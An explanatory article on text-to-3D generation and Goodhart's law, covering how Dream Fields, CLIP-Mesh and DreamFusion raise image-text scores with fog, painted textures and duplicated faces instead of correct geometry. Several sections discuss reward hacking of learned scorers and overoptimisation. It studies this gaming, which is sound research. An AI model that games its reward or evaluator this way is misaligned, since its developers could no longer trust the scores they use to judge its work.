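# Text-to-3D generation and Goodhart's law: objects that satisfy the prompt's score but not the intended geometry

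## How text becomes a 3D object, and where the score can part from the goal

Text-to-3D generation produces a three-dimensional computer model from a written description, called the prompt. A user types "a wooden chair" and receives an object to rotate on a screen, place in a game or print. The target is what the user needs from the object, in this case a chair that has the right shape, stands up and perhaps carries a person. Nobody can write all that down as a formula, so developers use a proxy score, a number that a computer can calculate and that usually rises as the object gets better. Most often, the score measures how well pictures of the object match the prompt. According to Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, such a number tends to lose its value as a guide once somebody optimises it.

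### Objects, pictures and the models that score them

Computers store shapes in several ways. A mesh is a surface of connected triangles, stored as a list of corner points and a list of which three points form each triangle. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a function that takes a position in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density (Caytuiro and Sipiran, 2025, *3D Shape Generation*). It has no explicit surface. High density means solid matter and low density means something like mist, and a NeRF can represent both equally well. Voxels, the small cubes of a regular 3D grid, are simpler than either, but their memory use grows with the cube of the resolution.

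A render is a 2D picture of the object from a chosen camera position. For a NeRF, the program sends a ray through each pixel and adds up the colours along it, weighted by density. Differentiable rendering also calculates how a small change to each number describing the object would change each pixel. If a scoring model can be used to find which pixel changes would raise the score, the chain rule of calculus converts them into changes to the object.

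Two kinds of model commonly supply the score. The first, CLIP, is a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors, so that matching images and texts get similar vectors. Its developers trained it on about 400 million image-text pairs, according to *Harnessing the Power of Training-Free Techniques* (2025). The second, an image diffusion model, learns by predicting the noise added to pictures. It produces a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step, guided by a text. A 3D system can use this model as a diffusion prior, which takes a render and gives a direction for changing it to look more like a picture of the prompt. Both kinds of model learned from flat images, and neither takes a 3D shape as input.

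### Two routes from prompt to object

The older of today's two main routes optimises each object against a 2D model. It dates from 2021, when Dream Fields used CLIP to fit a NeRF to a prompt. A year later, DreamFusion replaced CLIP with a diffusion prior, using a technique called score distillation sampling. The process starts with a shapeless NeRF, renders it from a random camera position, computes how the image should change to match the prompt better, and updates the NeRF to produce that change. It repeats these steps many times. This needs no 3D training data, but it is slow, and very little besides the 2D model constrains the shape.

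Feed-forward generators learn from 3D data and produce an object in one sampling run. *Interact3D* (2026) reports that the field has increasingly moved to them, gaining both speed and geometric accuracy. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) describes the two stages of TRELLIS, an open-source example. In the first, a model generates a compact code, a block of 16 × 16 × 16 cells with eight numbers in each, and a decoder expands it into a coarse grid of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels. In the second, another model adds detail, and decoders turn the result into a mesh, a radiance field or another format. Changing only the second stage mostly alters the texture, so if a chair is missing a leg, the leg was usually already missing from the coarse grid.

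The training set, TRELLIS-500K, combines filtered 3D assets from several public collections. *Text-Image Conditioned 3D Generation* (2026) notes that GPT-4o, a language model, wrote each object's caption. Such systems are attractive for their speed. *SeMo3D* (2026), built on the successor TRELLIS.2, needs about five seconds per object. Text has become a somewhat secondary input, though. According to *Beyond Prompts*, TRELLIS.2 mainly improves generation from images, and a user with only a sentence can have an image generator draw the object first.

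It is hard to tell which system leads in late 2026 because the makers do most of the comparing. Tencent released Hy3D 3.6, the newest model in its Hunyuan3D line, on 27 November. According to 钛媒体's Chinese news item *腾讯混元发布Hy3D 3.6，支持200万面与8K PBR贴图*, it accepts text or images and outputs up to two million faces. Tencent (2026) claims that the model clearly beat comparable models in blind evaluations with hundreds of professional artists. But the Russian news report *Tencent представила ИИ для создания 3D-моделей с геометрией до 2 млн полигонов* (2026) points out that the company named no rivals and published neither the test set nor the figures. *AssetGen* (2026) compares its generator with TRELLIS.2 and four unnamed commercial systems, and reports that one of the four often produced the strongest geometry. This result is more believable than a win for its own generator would have been, but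 it is of little use to buyers because the system is unnamed.

Even when a model is trained on real shapes, developers still use a 2D scorer to tune it after the main training, and people use one whenever they have to report how good the results are. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy3D 3.6 for professional 3D asset generation* (2026) reports that Tencent tunes Hy3D 3.6 on preference data. Other developers use reward models, which are networks whose scores serve as a training signal.

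A third route, which is only now emerging, has a general language model operate modelling software. 量子位's *GPT-6要“吃掉”3D公司？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working through the program Blender, with the specialised generator Meshy on one reference image of a blond swordsman. Meshy produced a figure with separate strands of hair and a patterned shield, while Astra produced a doll with hair like a helmet. The comparison is anecdotal because it uses only one image, and the same article shows Astra building a convincing house.

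### Proxy score, target and three gaps

Write θ for the numbers that describe an object, c for a camera, g(θ, c) for the render of the object from that camera, y for the prompt, and s for a function that scores one picture against the prompt. The proxy score is then

P(θ) = average over c of s(g(θ, c), y)

and T(θ) is the target, the degree to which the object meets the user's actual requirement. *3DGen-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for 3D generators, computes scores in just this way, as averages over four views. With a diffusion prior the optimiser receives a direction of change instead of a plain number, but the structure is the same: the signal comes from renders, one camera at a time. The choice of cameras belongs to the definition of P. *Harnessing the Power of Training-Free Techniques* warns that the CLIP score of one and the same object can depend heavily on the viewing angle, so a developer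 can raise P by moving the cameras and leaving the object alone.

P can diverge from T at three points, and the earliest is the prompt. Many different chairs satisfy "a wooden chair", and the user may want only one of them. *SeMo3D* roughly measures how much a text prompt leaves open. It reports the Chamfer distance (the average distance from points on one surface to the nearest points on another) between TRELLIS's outputs and the reference objects. The distance was 0.0413 when TRELLIS worked from an image and 0.0736, nearly 80% more, when it worked from text. Not all of that gap comes from what the text leaves open, since *GAP3D* (2026) attributes part of the weakness to the CLIP text encoder in TRELLIS and similar systems, which cuts off text after 77 tokens (words or pieces of words) and handles combinations of properties poorly. The larger distance also doesn't show how often TRELLIS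 made mistakes, because a chair can fit its caption perfectly and still differ greatly from the particular chair in the dataset.

The score may not reflect even what the prompt states explicitly. In *LucidDreaming* (2023), scenes with the wrong number of objects, or with objects in the wrong places, got CLIP scores comparable to those of scenes that followed the prompt. This argument favors the paper's own method, which looked better than its rivals but scored about the same. The complaint is still fair, because anyone can check the number of objects by counting them.

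Pictures also leave out part of the shape. If two objects give identical renders from every camera in the average, P assigns them the same number, whatever s is. A carved relief and a flat board with painted shadows can look nearly identical from the front. More cameras help, but none can show a sealed interior. Averaging causes another problem, because no term in P compares one view with another. If an animal has a face on every side (the Janus problem), each camera gets a good frontal picture, and each picture raises the average.

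Scorers that estimate shape from colour run into the same difficulty. *Nabla-R2D3* (2025) fine-tuned a 3D generator with a reward from a network that estimates surface directions from a single colour render. For some prompts, including a juice carton with grapes printed on it, the network got these directions wrong and so steered the generator towards wrong geometry. *Flow Matching Reinforcement for 3D Mesh Generation via Dynamic Homing Optimization* (2026) gives Google's Gemini model a reference image and six standard views of the mesh, and asks for one overall grade from 1 to 5. A judge that sees the views side by side can at least detect a duplicate face, but it still grades only the outside of the object.

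Finally, an object's shape does not fully determine whether it works. Whether a chair holds a person also depends on its material and the strength of its joints, and a hinge needs a gap between its parts that may be narrower than a pixel. For digital use, the arrangement of the faces that make up the surface also matters. The same surface can consist of tidy four-sided faces that follow the form or of a tangle of triangles, and the renders may look identical. Tripo AI (2026), announcing its model Tripo P2.0, quotes its chief scientist calling this arrangement "the wall between AI-generated 3D and real production", since game and film studios build on four-sided faces. He was selling a product that makes them, but the distinction is real, because an animator can reject a mesh even when every render of it is flawless.

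### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that an observed statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that cause this breakdown. Their goal G and metric M correspond to T and P here.

In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for favourable noise. A developer who generates a hundred chairs and keeps the one with the highest CLIP score is selecting partly for how well a chair happened to face the cameras. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact metric. The harm depends on how the errors are distributed. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* models the proxy as true value plus an independent error. If large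 errors are rare enough (as with a normal distribution), harder selection keeps yielding more value. If the error has much heavier tails than the value, extreme selection yields no more value than an average draw, because it selects for large errors instead. Independence is a strong assumption, and without it, according to the post, an optimised result can be worse than a random one.

Extremal failure occurs when optimisation pushes the object outside the range in which the proxy and the goal were correlated. For example, a NeRF can turn into speckled fog unlike any photograph in CLIP's training data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because the behaviour can change sharply as the optimisation gets stronger.

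Causal failure comes from intervening on the wrong link in a causal chain. In a photograph, depth causes shading, and shading affects the score. An optimiser that paints shading directly onto a flat surface raises the score without creating depth. Adversarial failure requires another agent with its own aims, such as a company that tunes its generator to a public leaderboard's known cameras and judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training against learned reward models, treats adversarial effects as unlikely in its own experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose. The same presumably applies to a NeRF optimised by gradient descent.

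*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that the regressional case hardly resembles what Goodhart described. For 3D objects, the causal and extremal variants matter most anyway, because an optimiser that controls every colour and density value can do far more than select the highest-scoring object from a batch.

Optimising a proxy doesn't always do harm. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which true value is x + y, limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither x nor y can fall below zero, and the proxy counts only x. Maximising the proxy leads to about x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. That is worse than starting at (3, 3), where the value is 6, but slightly better than starting at (2, 2), where it is 4. If x is how good the object's resemblance is in pictures and y is how sound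 its geometry is, optimising the same score can improve a crude blob but ruin a decent chair.

### Telling proxy failure from other faults

A bad object can result from a flawed score, an optimiser that stopped too early, or a vague prompt. These causes can be separated by computing P for a right object and a wrong one for the same prompt. If the wrong object scores at least as high, the case is a proxy failure. If the right object scores higher but the system still delivered the wrong one, the search was too weak, and more steps or a better starting point may fix the problem. More steps can make a proxy failure worse.

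To rule out a vague prompt as the cause, the comparison must use two objects that any careful reader of the prompt would rank in the same order. If a user wanted an armchair but didn't say so and got a kitchen chair, the score is not at fault. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) state the general condition formally in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*: a proxy reward is misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order of preference that the true objective implies.

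*Let 2D Diffusion Model Know 3D-Consistency for Robust Text-to-3D Generation* (2023) shows such a pair, in which an inconsistent scene scores higher on a CLIP-based metric than a consistent one. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Human-Aligned Evaluator for Text-to-3D Generation* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows another, in which CLIP scores one object higher and human judges prefer the other. A hand-picked pair proves that the score can fail. Estimating how often it fails requires larger samples and some measurement of T, whether human ratings, a reference shape or a physical test, each of which has its own errors.

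Tracking P and T during training can also show whether P rises while T falls. *Nabla-R2D3* reports this pattern in its own method, where shapes fine-tuned for too long over-optimise the reward and gradually lose their natural geometry. The paper calls this reward hacking, which means raising a reward by exploiting the scorer's errors. *OuroReward* (2026) explicitly tests for reward hacking by checking whether gains on the scorers used in training carry over to held-out evaluators. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence if the held-out evaluators also work from renders, because they can share the blind spot.

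Few text-to-3D papers mention reward hacking, and they rarely name Goodhart's law. Applying the law to most of their results is therefore an interpretation, since the researchers wrote about view consistency, poor geometry or unreliable metrics. Wang and colleagues do make the connection, calling the Janus problem a "classic instance" of exploiting an evaluator. They go too far when they add that the generator "reverse-engineers" the scorer's blind spots, because gradient steps only follow whatever raises the score, and an extra face raises it.

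## Dream Fields: optimising image-text similarity directly

The simplest way to make a 3D object with CLIP is to keep adjusting the object until its similarity score stops rising. Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021) used almost exactly this method in *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*. Their system needed no 3D training data, at a time when captioned 3D datasets covered only a handful of object types. It trained a new NeRF for every caption, which took a little over an hour on eight processor cores.

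With CLIP similarity as the score s, and θ, c, g and y as before, the loss, which is the quantity that training lowers, is

L(θ) = −s(g(θ, c), y) − λ · min(τ, T(θ, c))

CLIP's vectors for the render and the caption both have length 1, and s is their dot product, so the first term is lowest when the vectors point the same way. In the second term, T is the average transmittance, the share of light that passes through the scene without hitting anything. The constant λ weights this term, and τ caps T's contribution. Each training step uses one random camera c.

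### How a high CLIP score can come from fog

When Jain and colleagues optimised only the CLIP term, they got partly transparent patches floating close to the camera, and matter that filled the whole image instead of forming one object. The textures matched the caption but the geometry was unrealistic, and these renders still had high CLIP scores.

A picture at CLIP's usual input size has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or about 150,000 numbers. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to each number raises the score. If an optimiser shifts every number by a tiny amount ε in that direction, the score rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Because that sum has about 150,000 terms, the score can rise a lot even when each change is too small to see.

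*FuseDream* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the effect on flat images. The researchers applied one such step to a photograph and got an almost identical picture with a much higher CLIP score. They also took a picture of a dog from an image generator and optimised it for "A photo of a cat", changing only the generator's input. This prevented the optimiser from adding arbitrary noise, but the score still rose, and the picture still showed a dog, in slightly different colours. Computer vision researchers call this an adversarial example, but there is no opponent, and in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms it is closer to extremal failure.

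Using a NeRF probably makes it easier to raise the score without producing the intended geometry. A little density anywhere along a ray changes the colour of a pixel, so a thin haze can raise the score through small changes to the image. Haze next to one camera covers much of that camera's image and little of the others, so the optimiser can adjust each view separately. Turning haze into a solid chair takes large, coordinated changes, which may well lower the score along the way. Gradient steps follow the immediate slope, so the optimisation can easily get stuck at a hazy solution.

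### What the safeguards block

Dream Fields places its cameras at random angles on a full circle around the object. Sampling from a narrow range instead tended to produce a flat, billboard-like object that looked realistic from the front but not from the side. The full circle prevents this because the same density has to match the prompt from every angle.

The transmittance term discourages fog and clutter by rewarding scenes that let light through. The reward stops increasing at τ = 88%, which leaves room for a solid object covering about 12% of the picture. Without this cap, the reward would keep pushing towards an empty scene. Dream Fields also had to start τ at 40% and raise it over the first 500 steps to stop scenes from vanishing completely.

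A solid object that covers 12% of the picture gives an average transmittance of 88%, but so does a haze that absorbs 12% of the light everywhere. With a plain white or black background, training produced the haze. Dream Fields therefore puts a random background behind the object at each step, such as blurred noise or a checkerboard. Most of the background shows through a thin haze and spoils the match with the caption, while a solid object hides whatever is behind it. With random backgrounds alone, the scene can fill up with opaque material until no background is visible. The transmittance term penalises this, so each safeguard does little without the other.

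Finally, the program sets all density outside a central cube to zero. The cameras are well outside the cube, so nothing can form right in front of them.

Jain and colleagues tested the changes by generating two objects for each of 153 captions and counting how often a CLIP model matched a render to its caption. Adding the transmittance term to a version with plain backgrounds changed the match rate from 25.8% to 23.7%, which is within the margin of error. Random backgrounds then raised it to 44.1%, a redesigned network to 52.0% and the cube to 65.4%. The last addition, which tracks the object's centre, lowered the rate to 59.8%, but the researchers kept it.

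Dream Fields tested the transmittance term separately in a second comparison, in which every version had random backgrounds. The score was 35.3% without the term and 62.1% with it. The paper reports this as a gain of 26.8%, meaning percentage points; the relative gain is about 76%. A variant that multiplied the CLIP score by the transmittance got 34.6% without a cap and 62.1% with one, so rewarding transparency without a cap did not improve the score in this variant. Random noise added to the densities gave 47.7%, and a penalty on half-transparent rays gave 50.3%.

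### CLIP R-Precision and the held-out evaluator

These comparisons use CLIP R-Precision, which *Benchmark for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, by Park, Azadi and colleagues, introduced for flat images. CLIP compares each generated image with a list of captions, 100 in that paper, and the image counts as correct if the caption that produced it gets the highest similarity. The score is the percentage of images that are correct. It tests recognition, so an ugly or misshapen chair passes if CLIP rates it as more similar to its own caption than to any other on the list.

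Park and colleagues wanted to evaluate image generators with a model that had not been used to train them. The older R-Precision relied on a matching model that many generators also optimised, which inflated their scores. CLIP was independent of the generators they tested but not of Dream Fields, so Jain and colleagues optimised one image-text model and scored the results with a different, held-out one. They also rendered the test images from an elevation of 45°, while the training cameras stayed at 30°. Later work on reinforcement learning, such as *OuroReward*, uses held-out evaluators for the same reason.

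They repeated the test with three models. Two are versions of CLIP, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, which cut a picture into patches 32 or 16 pixels wide. The third, LiT, is a similar model trained on 3.6 billion captioned images, compared with CLIP's 400 million. The table gives R-Precision in percent, and bold type marks results where the judge is also the optimised model.

| Pictures | Judge: ViT-B/32 | Judge: ViT-B/16 | Judge: LiT |
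|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 77.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |
| Objects optimised with ViT-B/32 | **86.6** | 74.2 | 42.8 |
| Objects optimised with ViT-B/16 | 59.8 | **93.5** | 35.6 |
| Objects optimised with LiT | 59.5 | 66.7 | **88.9** |

Every model scores the objects optimised against it higher than the real photographs that the captions describe. With ViT-B/16, the objects score 93.5% and the photographs 79.1%. When a different model does the scoring, the objects always score lower than the photographs. The researchers treat the high scores from the model used for optimisation as a sign of overfitting.

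The LiT column suggests that the two CLIP versions are poor checks on each other. Objects optimised with ViT-B/32 score 74.2% with the other CLIP model, almost as high as photographs, but only 42.8% with LiT. LiT matches real photographs about as well as the CLIP models do, so general weakness can't explain the gap. The two CLIP models were trained on the same dataset and probably share some of their errors.

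Jain and colleagues used LiT to optimise objects for 79 captions, running for up to ten times the usual number of steps. The training loss kept improving throughout, but the held-out score, R-Precision under ViT-B/32, declined after 5,000 to 10,000 steps. Some of the new details were unrealistic, including floating text. The team stopped most of their measured runs at 10,000 steps for this reason. In another test, however, 20,000 steps with sharper renders raised the held-out score from 59.5% to 68.3%, so the turning point isn't fixed.

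Evaluating the objects with a different image-text model still scores only their rendered images. In *DreamFusion*, Poole, Jain and colleagues (2022) removed the colour from objects made with their own version of Dream Fields, and held-out R-Precision fell from 78.6% to 1.3%.

### Lee and Chang's tests of pure CLIP guidance

Dream Fields combined so many safeguards that it was hard to tell which ones prevented adversarial results. *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models* (Lee and Chang, 2022) varied them more systematically. Most of its experiments used an explicit voxel grid, in which the optimiser sets the density and colour of each cell directly.

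They tested three ways of altering a render before CLIP scores it. The first shifts colours, moves the picture and cuts out pieces. The second adds random backgrounds, as in Dream Fields, and the third distorts the perspective. Averaging over altered copies helps because a tiny pattern tuned to one exact picture rarely survives all the alterations. In Liu and colleagues' cat example, optimising such an average quickly turned the dog into a white cat.

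With no alterations, Lee and Chang's objects were noisy and didn't match their captions. Colour shifts and cut-outs alone produced recognisable textures on scattered specks of density. Random backgrounds alone gathered the density into one connected object. Using both gave objects that clearly matched the text. Adding perspective distortion removed stray background texture around an apple tree, but it made a plate of food look smooth and almost cartoonish. Lee and Chang judged the results by eye on a few prompts, so the alterations' order of importance is tentative.

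The alterations also failed completely without a further term that favours matter inside a central sphere. The grid stayed empty, with gradients close to zero. Lee and Chang suspect that the alterations make the score too discontinuous for any density to start forming. But the sphere term creates a clearly visible round halo around the object, so they switch it off partway through training.

Lee and Chang also compared five CLIP models as guides. Two older convolutional networks produced very noisy objects. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 produced coherent ones, with finer detail from ViT-B/16, but the largest model, ViT-L/14, produced noisy ones again. They hypothesise that adversarial images become easier to find once a model grows past a certain size. If so, a stronger scorer could be a worse optimisation target, in 3D and well beyond it. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single large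 model and a few pictures, and the ViT-L/14 runs seem to have used half as many altered copies per step.

ViT-L/14 did become useful in combination with a smaller model. The first 5,000 of 15,000 steps optimised only the smaller model's score, and the rest optimised both. Flowers and a bonsai came out with finer detail than either model produced alone. A pizza got worse, perhaps because different pizzas scored highly under the two models. An ensemble makes a purely adversarial solution harder to find, since the same pattern has to raise both scores, but it offers little protection against errors that the models share.

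The best scores came from changing how the object is stored. An explicit grid of 140 × 140 × 140 cells has about 11 million free values, and the optimiser can change any one of them without changing its neighbours. In the implicit version, two small networks calculate each cell's density and colour from its position, which makes isolated specks harder to produce. The explicit version produced an incomplete honey jar and the implicit version a whole one. After optimisation with ViT-B/16 on the Dream Fields captions, the explicit grid scored 83.01% and the implicit grid 88.24% on the held-out ViT-B/32, compared with 59.8% for Dream Fields. On ViT-B/16 itself, the explicit grid scored 90.85%, the implicit grid 98.69% and Dream Fields 93.5%. Dream Fields therefore scores higher than the explicit grid on ViT-B/16, but 23 points lower on the held-out model.

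Jain and colleagues had also tried an explicit voxel grid and got only 37.0% under the same pair of models, so storage alone does not explain the difference. Lee and Chang's extra alterations and smoothing terms probably account for much of it.

The 88.24% is also somewhat suspect. It is 11 points above the score for real photographs under ViT-B/32, yet Lee and Chang describe several prompts on which every system failed. A render of a single object may illustrate its caption more clearly than a cluttered photograph does, or the held-out model may be similar enough to the one used for optimisation that its scores are partly inflated too. R-Precision can't distinguish between these explanations.

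The score can also miss differences that people notice. Measured with ViT-B/32, Dream Fields objects scored 59.5% when optimised with LiT and 59.8% when optimised with ViT-B/16, but Jain and colleagues saw the most detailed geometry with LiT. Lee and Chang found many results unrecognisable when they ran Dream Fields with ordinary CLIP, and they credit LiT for much of the quality of the published examples.

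### CLIP-Mesh and the saturated score

*CLIP-Mesh* (Khalid, Xie and colleagues, 2022) replaced the NeRF with a mesh. The method starts from a sphere with 600 vertices and optimises their positions together with the surface texture. A penalty pulls each vertex towards the average position of its neighbours, because the CLIP score alone can leave the mesh tangled. A mesh can't become a diffuse fog, but the optimiser can still raise the score by changing the texture instead of the shape. The method's pyramid of Giza has small people on its side, and its Mount Everest has the word "Everest" written on the slope and the summit. Like the floating text in the long Dream Fields runs, a written word can raise CLIP's score for the thing it names.

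Holes are another problem, since bending a sphere never produces one. Khalid and colleagues partly get around this by allowing the texture to be transparent. The gap inside a mug's handle could then look open in a render even though the mesh there is closed.

On the Dream Fields captions, CLIP-Mesh scored 96.7% with ViT-B/16 as both guide and judge, and 67.8% with ViT-B/32 as the judge. With ViT-B/32 as the guide, it scored 91.4% when the same model was the judge and 75.8% when a different model was. The paper also shows how easily a held-out judge can end up influencing the optimisation. Khalid and colleagues added a network that predicts a CLIP image vector from a caption, and rewarded renders for matching the prediction. They had trained this network on ViT-B/32 vectors. Adding it to a system guided by ViT-B/16 raised the ViT-B/32 score from 62.7% to 77.7%, but raised the ViT-L/14 score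 only from 70.5% to 74.5%, which is probably the fairer estimate of the improvement.

*TextMesh* (Tsalicoglou, Manhardt and colleagues, 2023) later compared its own method with CLIP-Mesh and with DreamFusion, which optimises against a diffusion prior, on 35 prompts from DreamFusion's public gallery.

| Method | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Mesh | 100 | 100 | 99.0 |
| DreamFusion | 94.3 | 97.1 | 97.1 |
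| TextMesh | 91.4 | 91.4 | 94.3 |

Tsalicoglou and colleagues found that CLIP-Mesh's objects looked the worst of the three, and they attribute its high scores to its use of CLIP in training. This explanation fits the first column best. Khalid and colleagues used ViT-B/32 for their main examples, and the comparison ran their code with its default settings, so it probably used the same model. If so, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 were technically held out, but CLIP-Mesh scored nearly perfectly with them as well.

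Shared errors within the CLIP family may be one reason. The test was also easy, because the gallery prompts describe very different things, such as a knight chess piece and a cottage with a thatched roof, so a judge can match even a crude object to its prompt. On the 153 Dream Fields captions, some of which describe similar flower arrangements, CLIP-Mesh was far from perfect under a held-out judge.

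A score of 100% means that the renders contain something by which CLIP can identify each prompt, and a low score would have been a clear sign of failure. But the scores can't show that CLIP-Mesh is better than DreamFusion. Each prompt is worth almost three points, so DreamFusion's 94.3% means it missed two prompts, and a method already at 100% has no room to show improvement. The score also doesn't measure whether the mesh has the right shape.

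If CLIP-Mesh's objects are worse, this is a proxy failure, but the judgement that they look worse comes from the TextMesh researchers, whose own method ranked last on the metric. Their survey of 30 people compared TextMesh's objects before and after retexturing and did not include CLIP-Mesh. The published pictures do support their judgement. Their second metric, which compares the renders with real photographs, gives the two methods nearly the same score (57.5 for CLIP-Mesh and 57.4 for TextMesh, where lower is better). It uses the image encoder of ViT-B/32, probably the same model that CLIP-Mesh optimised against.

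## DreamFusion: pictures painted on flat geometry

DreamFusion kept the NeRF and random cameras of Dream Fields but replaced CLIP with Imagen, Google's text-to-image diffusion model. The resulting objects had much better shapes, but the optimiser could still raise the score by painting detail onto a surface instead of shaping it. Poole and colleagues had to design much of the system around that problem.

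### From the diffusion loss to score distillation

A diffusion model learns from pictures mixed with noise. For a picture x, the mixture is

z_t = α_t x + σ_t ε

Here ε is an image of pure random noise, t is the noise level, and α_t and σ_t set the proportions of picture and noise, with α_t² + σ_t² = 1. The network receives z_t, t and the caption y, and outputs a guess ε̂ at the noise. Training lowers the squared error of this guess,

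L_diff = E[ w(t) · ‖ε̂ − ε‖² ]

where E is the average over random t and ε, and w(t) weights the noise levels.

A trained network should guess well on pictures that resemble its training data, so the same loss looks usable as a score for renders. The developer freezes the network, puts the render x = g(θ, c) in place of the photograph, and changes the object θ to lower the loss. The chain rule gives the gradient, with constant factors absorbed into w(t):

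∇L_diff = E[ w(t) · (ε̂ − ε) · ∂ε̂/∂z_t · ∂x/∂θ ]

The term in brackets is the error in the guess. The next factor, the network's Jacobian, describes how the guess changes with each noisy pixel, and ∂x/∂θ describes how each pixel of the render changes with each number in the NeRF.

Poole and colleagues tried this loss and got unrealistic images, even when they optimised the pixels of a flat picture directly. The Jacobian is also expensive to compute and behaves badly at low noise levels. They simply left it out, which gives score distillation sampling (SDS):

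∇L_SDS = E[ w(t) · (ε̂ − ε) · ∂x/∂θ ]

The update works like an edit to the render. If ε̂ contains something that ε does not, the network has treated part of the render as noise, and gradient descent subtracts that part.

Deleting the factor is less arbitrary than it looks, because the shorter formula is itself the gradient of a different quantity, a weighted Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first distribution, q, is over noisy images made by adding noise to the render. The second, p, is the diffusion model's distribution of noisy images for the prompt. At each noise level, the divergence is the average of log q(z_t) − log p(z_t | y).

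The log q part contributes nothing to the gradient, because q is a bell curve of fixed width and moving its centre does not change its average log density. For the log p part, the derivation uses a known property of diffusion models, ε̂ ≈ −σ_t ∇log p(z_t | y). Since z_t changes by α_t times any change in x, the gradient of −log p with respect to θ is (α_t/σ_t) · ε̂ · ∂x/∂θ. Weighting each noise level by w(t)σ_t/α_t cancels the fraction. Subtracting ε makes individual updates less erratic. It does not change their average, because the noise has mean zero and is independent of the object.

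### Guidance as a hidden classifier

The derivation describes a search for likely pictures, but DreamFusion modifies the guess ε̂ in a way that changes the objective considerably. Classifier-free guidance runs the network twice, once with the prompt to get ε_y and once without it to get ε_0, and then exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = (1 + ω) · ε_y − ω · ε_0

Image generators typically use a guidance weight ω between 5 and 30. DreamFusion uses 100, because small weights gave overly smooth objects. Poole and colleagues think SDS needs the large weight because it is mode-seeking, meaning it settles on one highly typical solution. They also suggest that a NeRF works with a weight this large because its colours can't leave the valid range.

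The weight affects shape as well as colour. *Harnessing the Power of Training-Free Techniques* compared weights of 10, 50 and 100 and found that larger weights produced bigger objects with rougher surfaces. Lowering the weight from 100 to 10 during optimisation kept the size and smoothed the surface. The researchers interpret the roughness as geometric defects, though they show the weight's effect with example images rather than measurements of shape.

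Yu, Guo and colleagues (2023) argued in *Text-to-3D with Classifier Score Distillation* that guidance is what makes SDS work at all. They split the update into two terms:

ε̂ − ε = (ε_y − ε) + ω · (ε_y − ε_0)

The derivation justifies the first term but not the second, which comes from guidance. By Bayes' rule, log p(z_t | y) − log p(z_t) equals log p(y | z_t) plus a constant, so the guidance term raises the probability that a noisy render belongs to the caption y. This is the probability a classifier would estimate, although nobody trained a classifier here.

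In a run with ω = 40, Yu and colleagues found that the first term was several times larger than the second, the guidance term, before weighting. Multiplying the guidance term by 40 made it the larger of the two. The optimisation failed when they set ω to zero, while the guidance term alone produced good objects. In their user study, 30 people gave 2,289 responses, choosing objects made with guidance alone 59.4% of the time, DreamFusion's 30.3% and those of Magic3D, another SDS system, 10.3%. On 81 prompts, guidance alone had a CLIP R-Precision of 81.8%, compared with 73.1% for DreamFusion and 74.1% for Magic3D.

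The comparison with DreamFusion is a weak test of the two losses. Yu and colleagues took DreamFusion's objects from its website, and their own system used different diffusion models and a further refinement stage. A method that optimises recognisability also has an advantage on R-Precision. The failure at ω = 0 and the success without the first term are much better evidence, because those experiments changed the term in question.

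Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) reach a similar view by algebra in *Dive3D*, rewriting the SDS loss as (1 + ω) times the divergence from likely pictures of the prompt, minus ω times the divergence from likely pictures in general. At ω = 100 the weights are 101 and 100, so the loss is lowest for renders that fit the prompt but are unusual among pictures as a whole. This restates the same formula and adds no new evidence, but it shows how far a large weight moves SDS away from a search for realistic images.

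SDS is thus closer to Dream Fields than its derivation suggests, since both mainly optimise how well a network can match a render to a caption. One difference is that the implicit classifier receives noisy renders, and the noise probably masks many of the faint pixel patterns that raise a CLIP score. Even so, Yu and colleagues got artefacts when they applied the guidance term to flat images. They suspect that the 3D representation and the many cameras suppress these artefacts in 3D.

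### A squirrel on a board

A render can match the caption "a squirrel" even if the squirrel is only painted on a flat surface. Poole and colleagues point out that such a surface can look identical to a solid squirrel from some angles and under some lighting.

Placing cameras on all sides doesn't fully prevent this. A board seen from its edge is only a line, but a board with a picture on both faces shows at least half its width to any distant camera within 60° of facing either side. Those angles cover two thirds of a full circle. The surface also doesn't have to be flat. An egg-shaped lump with painted eyes, paws and fur has the wrong geometry even though it is consistent from every direction.

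DreamFusion counters this by separating colour from light. An ordinary NeRF stores the colour that reaches the camera, so a dark patch may be shade or paint. DreamFusion's version stores the colour of the material, ρ, and calculates the lighting separately:

colour = ρ × (ℓ_d × max(0, n · l) + ℓ_a)

ℓ_d is the colour of a lamp, ℓ_a is the colour of light arriving equally from everywhere, and l is the direction towards the lamp. The surface normal n is the direction that the surface faces. In a NeRF, the program takes n to be the direction in which density falls fastest. The product n · l is 1 where the surface faces the lamp and 0 where the light only grazes it.

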